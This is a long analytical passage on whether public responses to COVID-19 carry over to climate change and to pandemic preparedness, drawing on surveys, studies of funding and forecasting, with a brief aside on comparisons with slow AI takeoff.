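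The lasting effects of the 2026 crisis will depend on decisions that governments have only begun to make. In a later update, the IEA counted 109 countries with measures in response to the crisis, of which nearly 20 had announced structural ones, such as support for insulation or electric vehicles. The share seems higher in Europe. *Energy price spike* (Malacalza, 2026) reports about 125 measures across the European Union and Norway between April and June, and classes 62 of them as supply-side or structural. At least eight other countries moved the opposite way, planning to burn more coal or to review their plans for giving it up.

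In November the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said that "the energy world will never be the same again", a claim that would also have fitted the spring of 2020. His agency's forecast is more cautious. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that demand would be 4.4 million barrels a day lower in 2035 than under current policies if governments respond to the crisis by speeding up electrification, efficiency and the switch to other fuels. The forecast is conditional on those steps and does not predict whether governments will take them.

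## Whether a response to a fast threat carries over to a slow one

Pakistan's short-lived speed limits are a small piece of evidence against the fourth premise, that what worked against a fast threat will work against a slow one. The premise could fail even if the other three were true. People might choose to change their behaviour and keep it up for years, but only because the original danger was close to them.

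### Why it might carry over

The strongest case for the premise begins with the fact that both threats take less effort to address early, because infections multiply and CO2 accumulates. Funke (2020), in *Climate change after COVID-19*, cites an estimate that starting social distancing a week earlier in the United States could have avoided 55% of deaths, about 36,000, between mid-March and early May 2020, and a 2015 estimate that delaying climate action until 2025 would raise its cost by 37%. Both problems also need international cooperation, because each country benefits from the others' efforts and is tempted to rely on them. Schmidt sees this temptation as one reason why politicians avoid early and possibly harsh measures against either threat.

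People also made large sacrifices on expert advice. Pannell Discussions' *COVID-19 and environmental economics* (2020) reports that governments took faster and costlier action against the virus than they usually take on environmental issues, that politicians sought and followed scientific advice, and that most people complied despite the personal hardship. The modellers who advised the British government had assumed that 50% to 75% of people would comply, but surveys in April 2020 found that more than 80% were complying with social distancing, according to *Building a Social Mandate for Climate Action*. People who stopped seeing their friends on epidemiologists' advice might also accept a heat pump on the advice of climate scientists.

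Researchers who drew lessons for climate policy from the pandemic mostly did not claim that the public's response to the virus would carry over to climate change. *Five Lessons from COVID-19 for Advancing Climate Change Mitigation* (Klenert, Funke and colleagues, 2020) concluded that delay is costly, that policies must allow for biases in human judgement, that inequality can grow unless governments act in time, that global problems need several forms of international cooperation, and that people who turn science into policy should be open about their values. These lessons concern policy design, and none implies that someone who stayed at home to avoid a virus will change how she lives for the sake of the climate.

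The lesson about delay even counts against the premise, because it comes largely from governments' failure to act early. INET Oxford's *Climate policy after COVID-19*, a summary of the same research, argues that both threats require action while the danger still seems abstract. Most European governments closed their countries only after hospitals in northern Italy had filled up. If they treat climate change the same way, they will act only when the harm is obvious. Infections fell soon after the late shutdowns, but cutting emissions late does not remove the CO2 already in the air, so a country that waits for obvious harm will have to live with most of that harm.

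### How soon people can see a result

Suppose new infections in a country are doubling every five days, and tests detect each one ten days after it happens. On the day the government imposes a lockdown, 8,000 people catch the virus, but the evening news reports only the 2,000 who caught it ten days earlier. From then on, the lockdown halves new infections every ten days.

| Days since the lockdown began | Cases reported that day | Cases reported without a lockdown |
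|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 128,000 |

A lockdown may seem to be failing for the first ten days, but by the end of the month cases have visibly begun to fall, and people who stayed at home have reason to think they helped. The University of Hamburg's *Climate and COVID* puts the delay before infections show up at up to two weeks, compared with decades for the effects of climate policy.

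If a country emitting 300 million tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly as much as Britain, stopped overnight and emitted nothing for ten years, it would keep three billion tonnes out of the air. By the method used earlier for the 2020 fall in emissions, that would make the world about 0.0017°C cooler than it would otherwise have been. The global average temperature naturally varies by around a tenth of a degree from one year to the next, about sixty times as much. Even ending all emissions would therefore have no effect on the climate that the country's citizens could observe. If the country cut its emissions by a fifth instead, the difference would be 0.0003°C.

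Citizens can see wind farms, cleaner streets and yearly emissions figures, which show that the country has acted but not that anyone is safer for it. That makes it hard for politicians to win votes by acting early. Botzen, Duijndam and van Beukering (2020), in *Lessons for climate policy from behavioral biases towards COVID-19 and climate change*, call this the "not in my term of office" bias, one of six they list that affect how people respond to both COVID-19 and climate change. They point out that official reports had warned governments about pandemics for years and that almost none had prepared adequately. The risk of a pandemic was therefore itself a slow threat for most of its history, and governments neglected it in much the same way as climate change.

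### Fear, end dates and money

Staying at home in 2020 protected the person who stayed, so fear was enough to keep many people in without a law. A driver who gives up her car for the climate shares the benefit with eight billion people, and most of it comes years from now, so self-interest gives her almost no reason to do it. Many young people did accept lockdowns that mainly protected older people, which shows that people will make sacrifices for others. But they had rules and could see that their neighbours were following them too.

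Government action may also influence how seriously people take a threat. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic to combat climate change* found that participants considered government policy a more important influence on their response to the virus than on their response to climate change. Similarly, people in the American counties stayed in more after a neighbouring county had issued an order. This suggests that weak climate policy is partly a cause of people's inaction and not only a result of it.

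Most people also expected the restrictions to end, so someone who cancelled a holiday could see it as postponed until there was a vaccine. Someone who stops flying for the climate may be giving it up for life, because a limit on flying would have to last until planes no longer warm the planet, which may be longer than many passengers will live. The closest equivalent to a vaccine is cleaner equipment. For example, a household with an electric car charged with clean power can drive as much as it likes with few emissions.

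The gains and losses also fall on different people. In a lockdown, a waiter loses his job and an elderly stranger in the same city avoids a fatal infection a month later. With a fuel tax, a commuter pays now, and many of those who gain live in other countries or are not yet born. Voters may resist even a modest cost if they think it falls on the wrong people. In December 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests", many of whom came from car-dependent areas. Funke argues that people will support ambitious carbon pricing only if they feel its costs are fairly shared.

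During the shutdown, governments replaced much of the lost income. Britain, for example, paid 80% of the wages of furloughed employees, up to £2,500 a month. A state can borrow to do this for a year or so, but it cannot pay a large part of its workforce indefinitely. It can compensate smaller groups, such as coal miners whose pit has closed, until they retrain or retire. This part of the pandemic response could therefore carry over to a climate policy that puts relatively few people out of work.

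Climate change is the easier problem in one respect, because substitutes are available. Nothing replaced a visit to a grandmother in a care home, but a properly installed heat pump warms a house as well as a gas boiler does. Acting on the climate can therefore require much less sacrifice than a lockdown. Long-distance flying is an exception, which is one reason not to judge all climate policy by whether people will give up flights.

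Funke makes a similar point about total cost. In 2020 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to shrink by 4.9% that year. She contrasts this with an estimate that meeting the Paris climate agreement would lower annual consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points over the century, which she considers negligible. The comparison is a little unfair, because the effect of slower growth accumulates. After 80 years, consumption would be nearly 5% lower than otherwise, about the same proportion as the fall expected in 2020. But the loss would come gradually, and to much richer people. If consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year, after 80 years it would be about 4.7 times its present level instead of 4.9 times.

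### Citizens' assemblies instead of emergency orders

In *Building a Social Mandate for Climate Action*, Howarth and colleagues write that the pandemic should "emphatically not be seen as a model for climate action". They object to the misery it caused and to governments making decisions with no time to consult anyone. They also reject the fourth premise almost directly, saying that people's acceptance of drastic measures against Covid-19 does not imply they would accept them for the climate. They warn that some people, having experienced limits on travel and shopping, may recoil from any more.

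They still draw a hopeful lesson from the pandemic, that voters will sometimes put up with far more than politicians had long assumed. They argue that governments should therefore find out what people would accept through citizens' assemblies and juries, in which randomly chosen members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The aim is a "social mandate", meaning that the public accepts both the action and how the government decided on it. Howarth (2020) adds that this works only if governments take the recommendations seriously.

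The pandemic itself is weak evidence for citizens' assemblies, because more than four-fifths of people complied with rules that no assembly had discussed. Howarth and colleagues reply that an unplanned response can work briefly but is difficult to maintain. That is plausible, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. France provides a modest test. In June 2020, its citizens' convention of 150 people proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours. Parliament lowered the threshold to two and a half hours, and the ban covered only three routes when it took effect in 2023. The assembly helped to produce a permanent, though very small, limit on flying, which the lockdowns had not done.

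### Whether worry about the virus displaced worry about the climate

Some psychologists believe people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new danger reduces their concern about older ones. Worry about climate change fell after the 2008 financial crisis, for example. If the pandemic had the same effect, it would have made climate action harder even while showing that rapid change was possible.

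Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, found little sign that worry about Covid-19 had reduced concern about climate change. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, the danger to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. For the United Kingdom alone, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose Covid-19.

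The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* also found that people in the United States, Italy and China paid less attention to the climate as they paid more to the virus, but did not worry less about the climate.

*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) seems to contradict this. It uses a British panel survey from November 2019 and June 2020, with over 60,000 answers in all. On a scale from 0 (the economy should come first) to 10 (the environment should), people moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy. The share who named the climate or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by about one percentage point. People who had recently begun to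 worry about living costs moved particularly far towards the economy, while those who had been out of work both before and after the outbreak moved towards the environment. Beiser-McGrath suggests that the shift came from people trying to hold on to what they had.

The two British results are compatible, because one measures how serious people think climate change is and the other measures how they rank it against other problems. A woman whose employer is about to fail can think climate change is as dangerous as ever and still want the government to save her job first. Ranking matters more for policy, since governments have limited money and time. But a quarter of a point is a small change given that this was the worst economic slump in living memory, and neither study shows whether the change lasted. Responses also differed between groups. Science Norway reports that older Norwegians, who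 were most at risk from the virus, became less worried about the climate during the pandemic year.

The fourth premise requires experience of one threat to make people readier to act on the other, and the absence of much crowding out doesn't support that. Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, tested something closer to this in four experiments in the United States and Canada. Some participants read only about the pandemic, while others read that climate change resembles it because both problems grow exponentially and are best dealt with early. Across the experiments, the comparison increased worry about the climate by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 53rd. One possible reason for such a weak effect, Bergquist and colleagues suggest, is that readers noticed that measures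 against the virus show results within days, weeks or months, while climate policies take years or decades.

The same surveys were more encouraging for a green recovery. Participants chose between economic relief packages with randomly varied contents. Adding clean energy and a requirement that companies pollute less raised predicted support by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada, even though the greener packages cost about six times as much. Some of this was support for investment of any kind, since Americans liked roads and bridges nearly as much as clean energy. The result suggests that people are happy for governments to spend on the climate during another crisis, but it doesn't show that they would accept new limits on their own behaviour.

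### Limits on flying for the virus and for the climate

The most direct test of the fourth premise is a Norwegian survey that Steffen Kallbekken and Håkon Sælen describe in *Acceptability of restrictions on flying* (2021). In September 2020, they asked 1,010 adults seven questions about restricting leisure flights to contain the virus and seven nearly identical questions about restricting them to limit climate change. Each person answered both sets, in random order, so differences between respondents can't explain differences between the two sets of answers.

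In *Public support for air travel restrictions to address COVID-19 or climate change* (2021), Kallbekken and Sælen report that support was high for the virus restrictions and low for the climate ones, but that largely the same beliefs explained support in both cases. People were more supportive if they thought the threat was serious and close, expected the measure to work and to end soon, knew more about the subject and had more trust. They were less supportive if they expected the measure to hurt them or the poor. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers found no significant difference in support between the virus and climate restrictions. The gap arose because people saw Covid-19 as the more imminent threat and expected the measures against it to be shorter and more effective.

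This result may be encouraging, because it suggests that people have no special objection to climate policy itself. SimpliFlying's *Lost lessons, hazy skies* (2024), an aviation consultancy's newsletter, quotes the researchers' conclusion that fairly coercive limits on leisure flights "could be supported by a majority of the public" if people thought the limits were effective and the threat was more imminent.

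But the beliefs behind the gap are largely correct. Limits on flying for the climate would have to last much longer than those of 2020, and they would do less about the problem because aviation is a small source of emissions. Worsening floods and heatwaves could make the threat seem closer, but no information campaign can honestly promise that the limits will be brief. The survey also can't prove that changing people's beliefs would change their support, since people who dislike a measure may persuade themselves that it wouldn't work.

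Later evidence suggests that people's acceptance of restrictions in 2020 did not carry over to climate change. Norwegians interviewed for *Responsible tourists in the time of Covid-19?* had accepted the pandemic's travel rules, but thought people would react badly to restrictions after the pandemic. One said that "people want freedom to travel as they please". In More in Common's *Europe Talks Flying* (2024), only about one in four Europeans disapproved of others flying frequently. Most were worried about climate change, but this did not affect how they travelled.

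### Fatigue, trust and "climate lockdowns"

How quickly people tire of a restriction depends on what it requires of them. A study led by Anna Petherick at Oxford University, using surveys from 14 countries in 2020, found that people kept less distance from one another as the year went on but wore masks more. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes routine, whereas avoiding friends gets harder the longer it lasts. Like the results from Juneau, this finding favours measures that people stop noticing, such as better insulation.

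Fatigue can also turn into opposition. Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues at Aarhus University surveyed people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. Fatigue rose with time and with the strictness of the rules, and more fatigued people were more likely to support protests and believe conspiracy theories. A government that used emergency powers against a slow threat would therefore risk losing support long before it had results to show.

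Trust made compliance easier, but it could be lost quickly. In March 2020, people cut non-essential travel more in European regions where trust in politicians was higher. In late May, newspapers reported that the British prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had driven across England during the lockdown. A University College London study of about 40,000 people found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England, but not in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments. A thirty-year climate policy would have to last through many such episodes.

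The phrase "climate lockdown" shows how comparisons with the 2020 shutdown could harm the climate policies they were meant to support. In September 2020 the economist Mariana Mazzucato published the essay *Avoiding a Climate Lockdown*. She warned that unless governments reformed their economies, they might one day have to restrict private cars and ban red meat. Opponents of climate policy presented such warnings as evidence of a plan to impose these restrictions. In late 2022, Oxfordshire's county council approved a trial that would use cameras to fine drivers for using certain roads in Oxford at certain times. Rumours spread that the council meant to confine people to their neighbourhoods, though they could still have gone anywhere on foot, by bus or by driving round the ring road. About 2,000 people protested in the city in February 2023.

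A protest of that size is weak evidence of public opinion, and some of the marchers simply disliked the traffic scheme. But the fear had reached national politics by October 2023, when the British government promised to look at ways of stopping councils from using "15-minute cities" to police people's lives. The term refers to neighbourhoods where shops, schools and surgeries are all a short walk away. Few people before 2020 would have thought that a plan for local shops could lead to house arrest, but the idea was easier to believe after two years in which governments had told people when they could leave home.

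It is much harder to show that lockdowns turned the wider public against climate policy. Ipsos' *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* reports that public urgency and support had both fallen sharply by 2025. Among Green Party voters, for example, support for a tax on environmentally harmful foods fell from 71% to 58% between 2024 and 2025. Energy bills and the growing political dispute over net zero are more likely causes of such a recent drop than resentment about the 2020 lockdowns.

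### The comparison with advanced AI

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, applied the pandemic to a different long-run risk in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the world over several years instead of suddenly, which should give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most institutions had wasted them, so a slow takeoff would probably not go well unless institutions improved. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the pandemic had raised many new problems at once, which he did not expect with AI. He added that people would have longer to make decisions about AI and could prevent its problems from arising, which is hardly possible with a pandemic. His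 point about time is the least reassuring, because governments have had decades to act on climate change and have used much of that time to delay. Krakovna based her forecast on how institutions failed, whereas climate campaigners drew hope from how quickly people changed their habits.

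## What the experience changed in preparing for the next pandemic

If living through a shutdown makes people take distant dangers more seriously, the effect should appear first in how they prepare for another pandemic. Everyone now knows what that danger looks like, and nobody has to apply the lesson to a different one, such as climate change or AI. If concern about pandemics has faded, concern about threats people have never experienced is unlikely to have lasted. But good preparation for a pandemic would show only that people learn about a danger they have just been through.

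### A treaty that no country can sign yet

Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a global pandemic treaty. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The day before, they had voted for it by 124 to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Italy, Poland and Russia (IISD, *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement*). The agreement gives WHO no power to order a lockdown, which was meant to reassure critics who feared for national sovereignty.

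The agreement is not yet in force because one annex is missing. It sets out an exchange in which a country that finds a dangerous new virus immediately shares samples and the genetic sequence, and manufacturers that use them share the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their output as they made it, with at least half of that share free. This is meant to avoid a repeat of 2021, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines.

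Governments disagree about how strict manufacturers' obligations should be. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that African countries are calling for legally binding contracts between WHO and manufacturers, while the European Union wants a system that encourages research and attracts companies. Stricter terms would help poor countries only if companies still signed the contracts.

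Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until they finish it (WHO, 2026). They now hope to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect (The Irish Times, *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics*, 2025). In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A co-chair of the talks described considerable progress in November (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), but he had been confident in May too, so the list of open questions is probably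 a better guide to progress.

A more modest reform has already taken effect. In 2024, governments amended the International Health Regulations, the long-standing rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, to add a new top level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". According to New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, the changes came into force on 19 September 2025, and eleven of the 196 countries had rejected them. One was the United States, which rejected them in July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

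The amended regulations bind every country that doesn't object in time, whereas the agreement will bind only those that ratify it. Governments that had lost interest in pandemics could therefore let the regulations take effect by doing nothing.

### What governments funded and what they cut

The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, has paid for disease surveillance, laboratories and training in poorer countries since it opened in November 2022. By June 2026 its contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, and it had granted $1.4 billion to 67 projects in 128 countries (The Pandemic Fund, *Pandemic Fund Factsheet*, 2026). The third round of grants, in February 2026, accounted for $499.6 million of that (The Pandemic Fund, 2026). Across the three rounds, countries asked for more than six times the money available (The Pandemic Fund, *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary*, 2026).

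The Pandemic Fund puts its portfolio at $11.5 billion, but $10.1 billion of that comes from recipients' own budgets and from international partners. It credits its grants with "unlocking" this money, though governments and development banks would surely have spent some of it anyway. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing poorer countries would take another $10.5 billion a year from international donors. Everything pledged to the Fund since then would cover three to four months of that.

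Meanwhile, total health aid has more than halved, from a peak of $80.3 billion in 2021 to $38.4 billion in 2025, the lowest level since 2009. These are estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, reported by Euronews (2025). Much of the peak paid for Covid-19 vaccines and emergency care, so some fall was inevitable. But aid in 2025 was also lower than in 2019, so the retention rate is negative. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) forecasts that aid of all kinds from the main donor countries will fall by 6.9% in 2026, with the deepest cuts in health. In recent years Britain has cut its total aid by 45%, Germany by more than 36% and France by about a third, according to ISGlobal (2026).

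WHO has lost members as well as money. The United States, its biggest funder, left in January 2026. Argentina has also withdrawn, and WHO's assembly simply noted the decision (Czubaj, 2026, *Ninguna otra medida*). *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports a further American plan to stop funding WHO's regional partner in the Americas. WHO has also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 people who worked for it at the start of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Lin (2026) of the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

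WHO's budget for 2026–27 is $4.2 billion, roughly 15% less than the previous two-year budget of about $5 billion. Press reports often put the cut at 21% because they compare the new budget with an earlier proposal of $5.3 billion. The new budget is still larger than the $3.8 billion budgeted for 2020–21, but prices have risen by about a quarter since then, so WHO can do less with it than it could when the pandemic began.

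Rich countries have kept more of what they built for themselves. The yearly budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the American reserve of medical supplies, rose from $705 million in 2020 to $980 million in 2024, an increase of about 15% after inflation. The United States did worse after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when it gave out some 85 million respirator masks from the stockpile and never replaced most of them. The European Union set up a health emergency authority in 2021 and pays manufacturers to keep factories ready to make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year. It also passed a law requiring member countries to monitor sewage for signs of disease. England, which had no such law, stopped checking its sewage for the coronavirus in 2022.

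US vaccine funding has been less secure. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines were the first type of Covid vaccine to reach the public in 2020.

### Masks, hand washing, sick leave and vaccination

People mostly dropped the precautions of 2020 once they felt safe. The mask figures in the table come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the hospital figures from Sonya Makhni and colleagues at the University of Chicago. The flu and sickness figures are official British statistics.

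| Habit | Before | Peak | Later | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who wore a mask in shops all or most of the time | Close to 0 | 88% (February 2021) | 4% (October 2024) | 0.05 |
| Hand cleaning by staff at a Chicago hospital | 54.5% | 92.8% (March 2020) | 51.5% (August 2020) | −0.08 |
| People aged 65 and over in England vaccinated against flu | 72.4% (2019–20) | 82.3% (2021–22) | 74.9% (2024–25) | 0.25 |
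| Working hours lost to sickness in the UK | 1.9% (2019) | 2.6% (2022) | 2.0% (2024) | 0.14 |

The hospital result is striking because sensors recorded how often staff cleaned their hands, so it doesn't depend on their memory or honesty. Comparing the single highest and lowest days exaggerates the change. Still, staff trained in hygiene and surrounded by the disease had returned to their old habits within five months.

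Vaccination against other diseases has often fallen below its pre-pandemic level. Among front-line health workers in England, flu vaccination rose from 74% in 2019–20 to 77% the following winter, then dropped to about 43% by 2023–24. In the United States, the share of children starting school with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. About 95% is needed to stop measles from spreading, and the country had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most since 1992. Missed appointments and arguments over compulsory Covid-19 vaccines probably contributed to these declines. Worldwide, though, the share of infants who had all three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021 but recovered to 85% by 2024.

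Hours lost to sickness are a poor measure of whether people stay at home when they are infectious, because they also rise when more people are ill. Sick pay is easier to track. In the United States, the share of private-sector workers with paid sick leave grew from 73% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. But it had grown faster before the pandemic, from 61% in 2015, so there is no sign that the pandemic sped it up. A federal emergency law on sick leave expired at the end of 2020. Britain dropped its three-day wait for statutory sick pay for people with Covid-19, brought it back in 2022 and abolished it for all illnesses in April 2026. Home working may do more than either law, because an office worker with a cold can now avoid colleagues without losing a day's work.

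Indoor air has changed less than many engineers hoped. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for ventilating and filtering air to limit infection, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. England's schools received more than 300,000 carbon dioxide monitors, which show when a room needs fresh air, but teachers still have to open windows to let it in, even in winter.

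### Panic, neglect and resentment

Health officials often describe preparedness as a cycle of "panic and neglect". Governments spend freely during an outbreak, lose interest when it ends and are unprepared for the next one. The phrase was already common after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. One of the Pandemic Fund's stated purposes is to break this cycle.

Fading interest explains the broad pattern in health aid, but it explains less well why aid fell so far. Fading interest would return spending to its old level, but health aid dropped below that, largely because donors were cutting aid of every kind. Governments have not forgotten about pandemics either. In October 2026, 153 countries voted for a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics, and only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it (The Rio Times, *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*, 2026).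 A draft of the declaration describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*, 2026). Many of the governments that voted for the declaration have also cut money that would help countries prepare.

In the United States, preparedness suffered from deliberate decisions rather than neglect. Lin quotes a senior American health official who justified leaving WHO by accusing it of ignoring Taiwan's early warnings about the virus. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening officials' public health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. The people who passed these laws remembered the pandemic well but concluded that governments had done too much, and they have made another shutdown harder to order.

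These laws also show that legislation and equipment can preserve any lesson people draw from a crisis, whether or not it improves preparedness. Among the measures meant to improve preparedness, the amended regulations, the European sewage law and the reserved vaccine factories have outlasted masks and hand washing. But a law with an end date, like the American one on sick leave, lasts no longer than a habit might. The measures that survived best were those that would continue unless somebody acted to stop them. Aid and research grants, which need a new decision every year or two, suffered most. The American stockpile is an exception, since it has survived even though Congress has to renew its budget each year.

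Some advocates no longer expect memories of Covid-19 to bring in money for preparedness. In *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, Sassmannshausen (2026) reports that officials and drug-company executives meeting in Berlin wanted governments to treat preparedness as part of national security, where budgets are safer. The companies would benefit from the spending, but the proposal is a reasonable response to shrinking health budgets.

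### Whether better vaccines make up for smaller budgets

Societies may be better prepared even though many spend less, because scientists keep what they have learned when budgets are cut. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine less than eleven months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Its head, Richard Hatchett, claims that a vaccine against a new virus now takes "a fraction of the time it once took" if funding is steady (Pinching, 2026, *Ethiopia, Norway and UK boost global epidemic preparedness*). Norway and Britain have together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's next five years.

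The best-known opposing verdict comes from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018. Its *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that "the world is not safer from pandemics". This does not quite contradict Hatchett, because the Board accepts that there is far more knowledge and better equipment than before Covid-19, as The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026) reports, but argues that travel, conflict and environmental damage have increased the risk faster. Its 2026 report also focuses on the harm done by past emergencies, which is only indirect evidence of how ready countries are for the next one.

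The Board's evidence on mpox is more damaging to the optimistic view. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries affected, compared with 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines, even though a suitable vaccine existed when the outbreak began. The delay came from buying, approving and delivering doses, so faster laboratory work would not have shortened it.

This year's Ebola outbreak has been another test. Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now* reports that WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, when the outbreak had killed scores of people. On 25 September, 131 days later, a British ambassador spoke of thousands dead and of five vaccine candidates that Britain is supporting, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI and Backs World Bank* (2026). The outbreak is in a war zone, where testing a vaccine is unusually hard, so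 the response to a new respiratory virus might go better.

People in rich countries would probably get a vaccine sooner in the next pandemic than they did in the last. But researchers had worked on mRNA for decades before 2020, and governments paid for the last stage of development while the danger was at its height. Faster vaccines are therefore much stronger evidence that the technology improved than that the shutdown left people more willing to prepare for dangers they can't yet see.

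## How the forecasts of 2020 turned out and how to use the episode in a new one

In 2020, psychologists, energy analysts and ordinary people made many forecasts about life during and after the shutdown. Most of the dates they had in mind have passed, so we can now see who was right and which methods helped.

### What psychologists expected

Psychologists who spoke to the press about the pandemic often gave no reasons for their claims. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) collected 719 statements that 213 academic psychologists had made in English-language news articles between mid-March and mid-May 2020. Of these, 28% were predictions and the rest described what was already happening. In 27% of cases, the psychologist was speaking outside their own field. Nearly half of the statements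 (47%) came with no reason, and only a fifth of the reasons given referred to research. Journalists may have cut some of the reasoning, but psychologists referred to research no more often in articles they wrote themselves.

To find out how reliable such judgements were, the researchers asked 717 scientists, about four-fifths of them psychologists, and 394 members of the public how American society would change. Everyone answered in April or early May 2020, and the researchers later compared the answers with national data.

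| Aspect of American life | Scientists who had the direction right after six months |
|---|---|
| Depression | 89% |
| Political polarisation | 73% |
| Trust in other people | 61% |
| Charitable giving | 59% |
| Violent crime | 54% |
| Traditional values | 50% |
| Concern about climate change | 42% |
| Individualism | 35% |
| Loneliness | 17% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% |

On average, the scientists predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. The public was at least as accurate, and scientists who had studied a subject did no better on it than those who had not.

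Random guessing would not produce scores of 89% and 13%, though. Most of the scientists expected the pandemic to make people unhappier, which was right at first for depression but wrong for life satisfaction. Only 9% correctly predicted the direction of the change in depression after a year, because most expected a rise and it fell. Across the five topics with a full year of data, the scientists were right 35% of the time. Many had expected an early effect of the crisis to last.

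Most of the scientists also expected Americans to become less concerned about climate change, and they were wrong. The British surveys likewise found little sign of the virus displacing worry about the climate. Both scientists and the public generally expected worse outcomes than occurred. They tended to overestimate the size of changes even when they had the direction right, and the most confident people overestimated most.

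The unpredictability of 2020 doesn't fully explain the low scores. In the autumn, Hutcherson and colleagues asked another 270 scientists how much the same things had changed over the previous six months. They were right about the direction 51.9% of the time. People who can't tell what has just happened are unlikely to predict what will happen next very well, which is a good reason to begin a forecast with measurements.

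### Two tournaments with data

The scientists in that study probably answered mostly from intuition. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a study that gave researchers a better chance of being accurate by supplying past data. Teams forecast twelve monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received data for the previous 39 months and forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams received data up to September and forecast the remaining six months.

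The organisers scored each forecast like this:

score = average error of the forecast ÷ average change from one month to the next in the past data

If support for a party usually moves by two points a month and a team misses by six points on average, the team scores 3, and lower scores are better. The past data came from calmer years, so a score above 1 didn't necessarily mean a poor forecast. A fairer test is to compare the teams with simple methods over the same months. The organisers tried three: the average of past values, a straight line through them, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes typical of the past.

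The teams clearly beat all three simple methods on only one of the twelve measures in May and on five in November. At least one simple method matched or beat the teams on eleven measures in May and eight in November. That comparison is a little harsh on the teams, because nobody knows beforehand which simple method will do best. The teams did worse overall than the average of the three methods in May and slightly better in November. In May they also did no better than a crowd of 802 ordinary Americans on eight of the measures.

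The May forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the following six, although later months would normally be harder to predict. Many of the quantities being forecast moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then began to return to their old levels. Forecasts that stayed close to the figures from early 2020 therefore became more accurate over time.

Some habits went with smaller errors:

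- *Using past data.* About half of the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in May their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that used the data did better.
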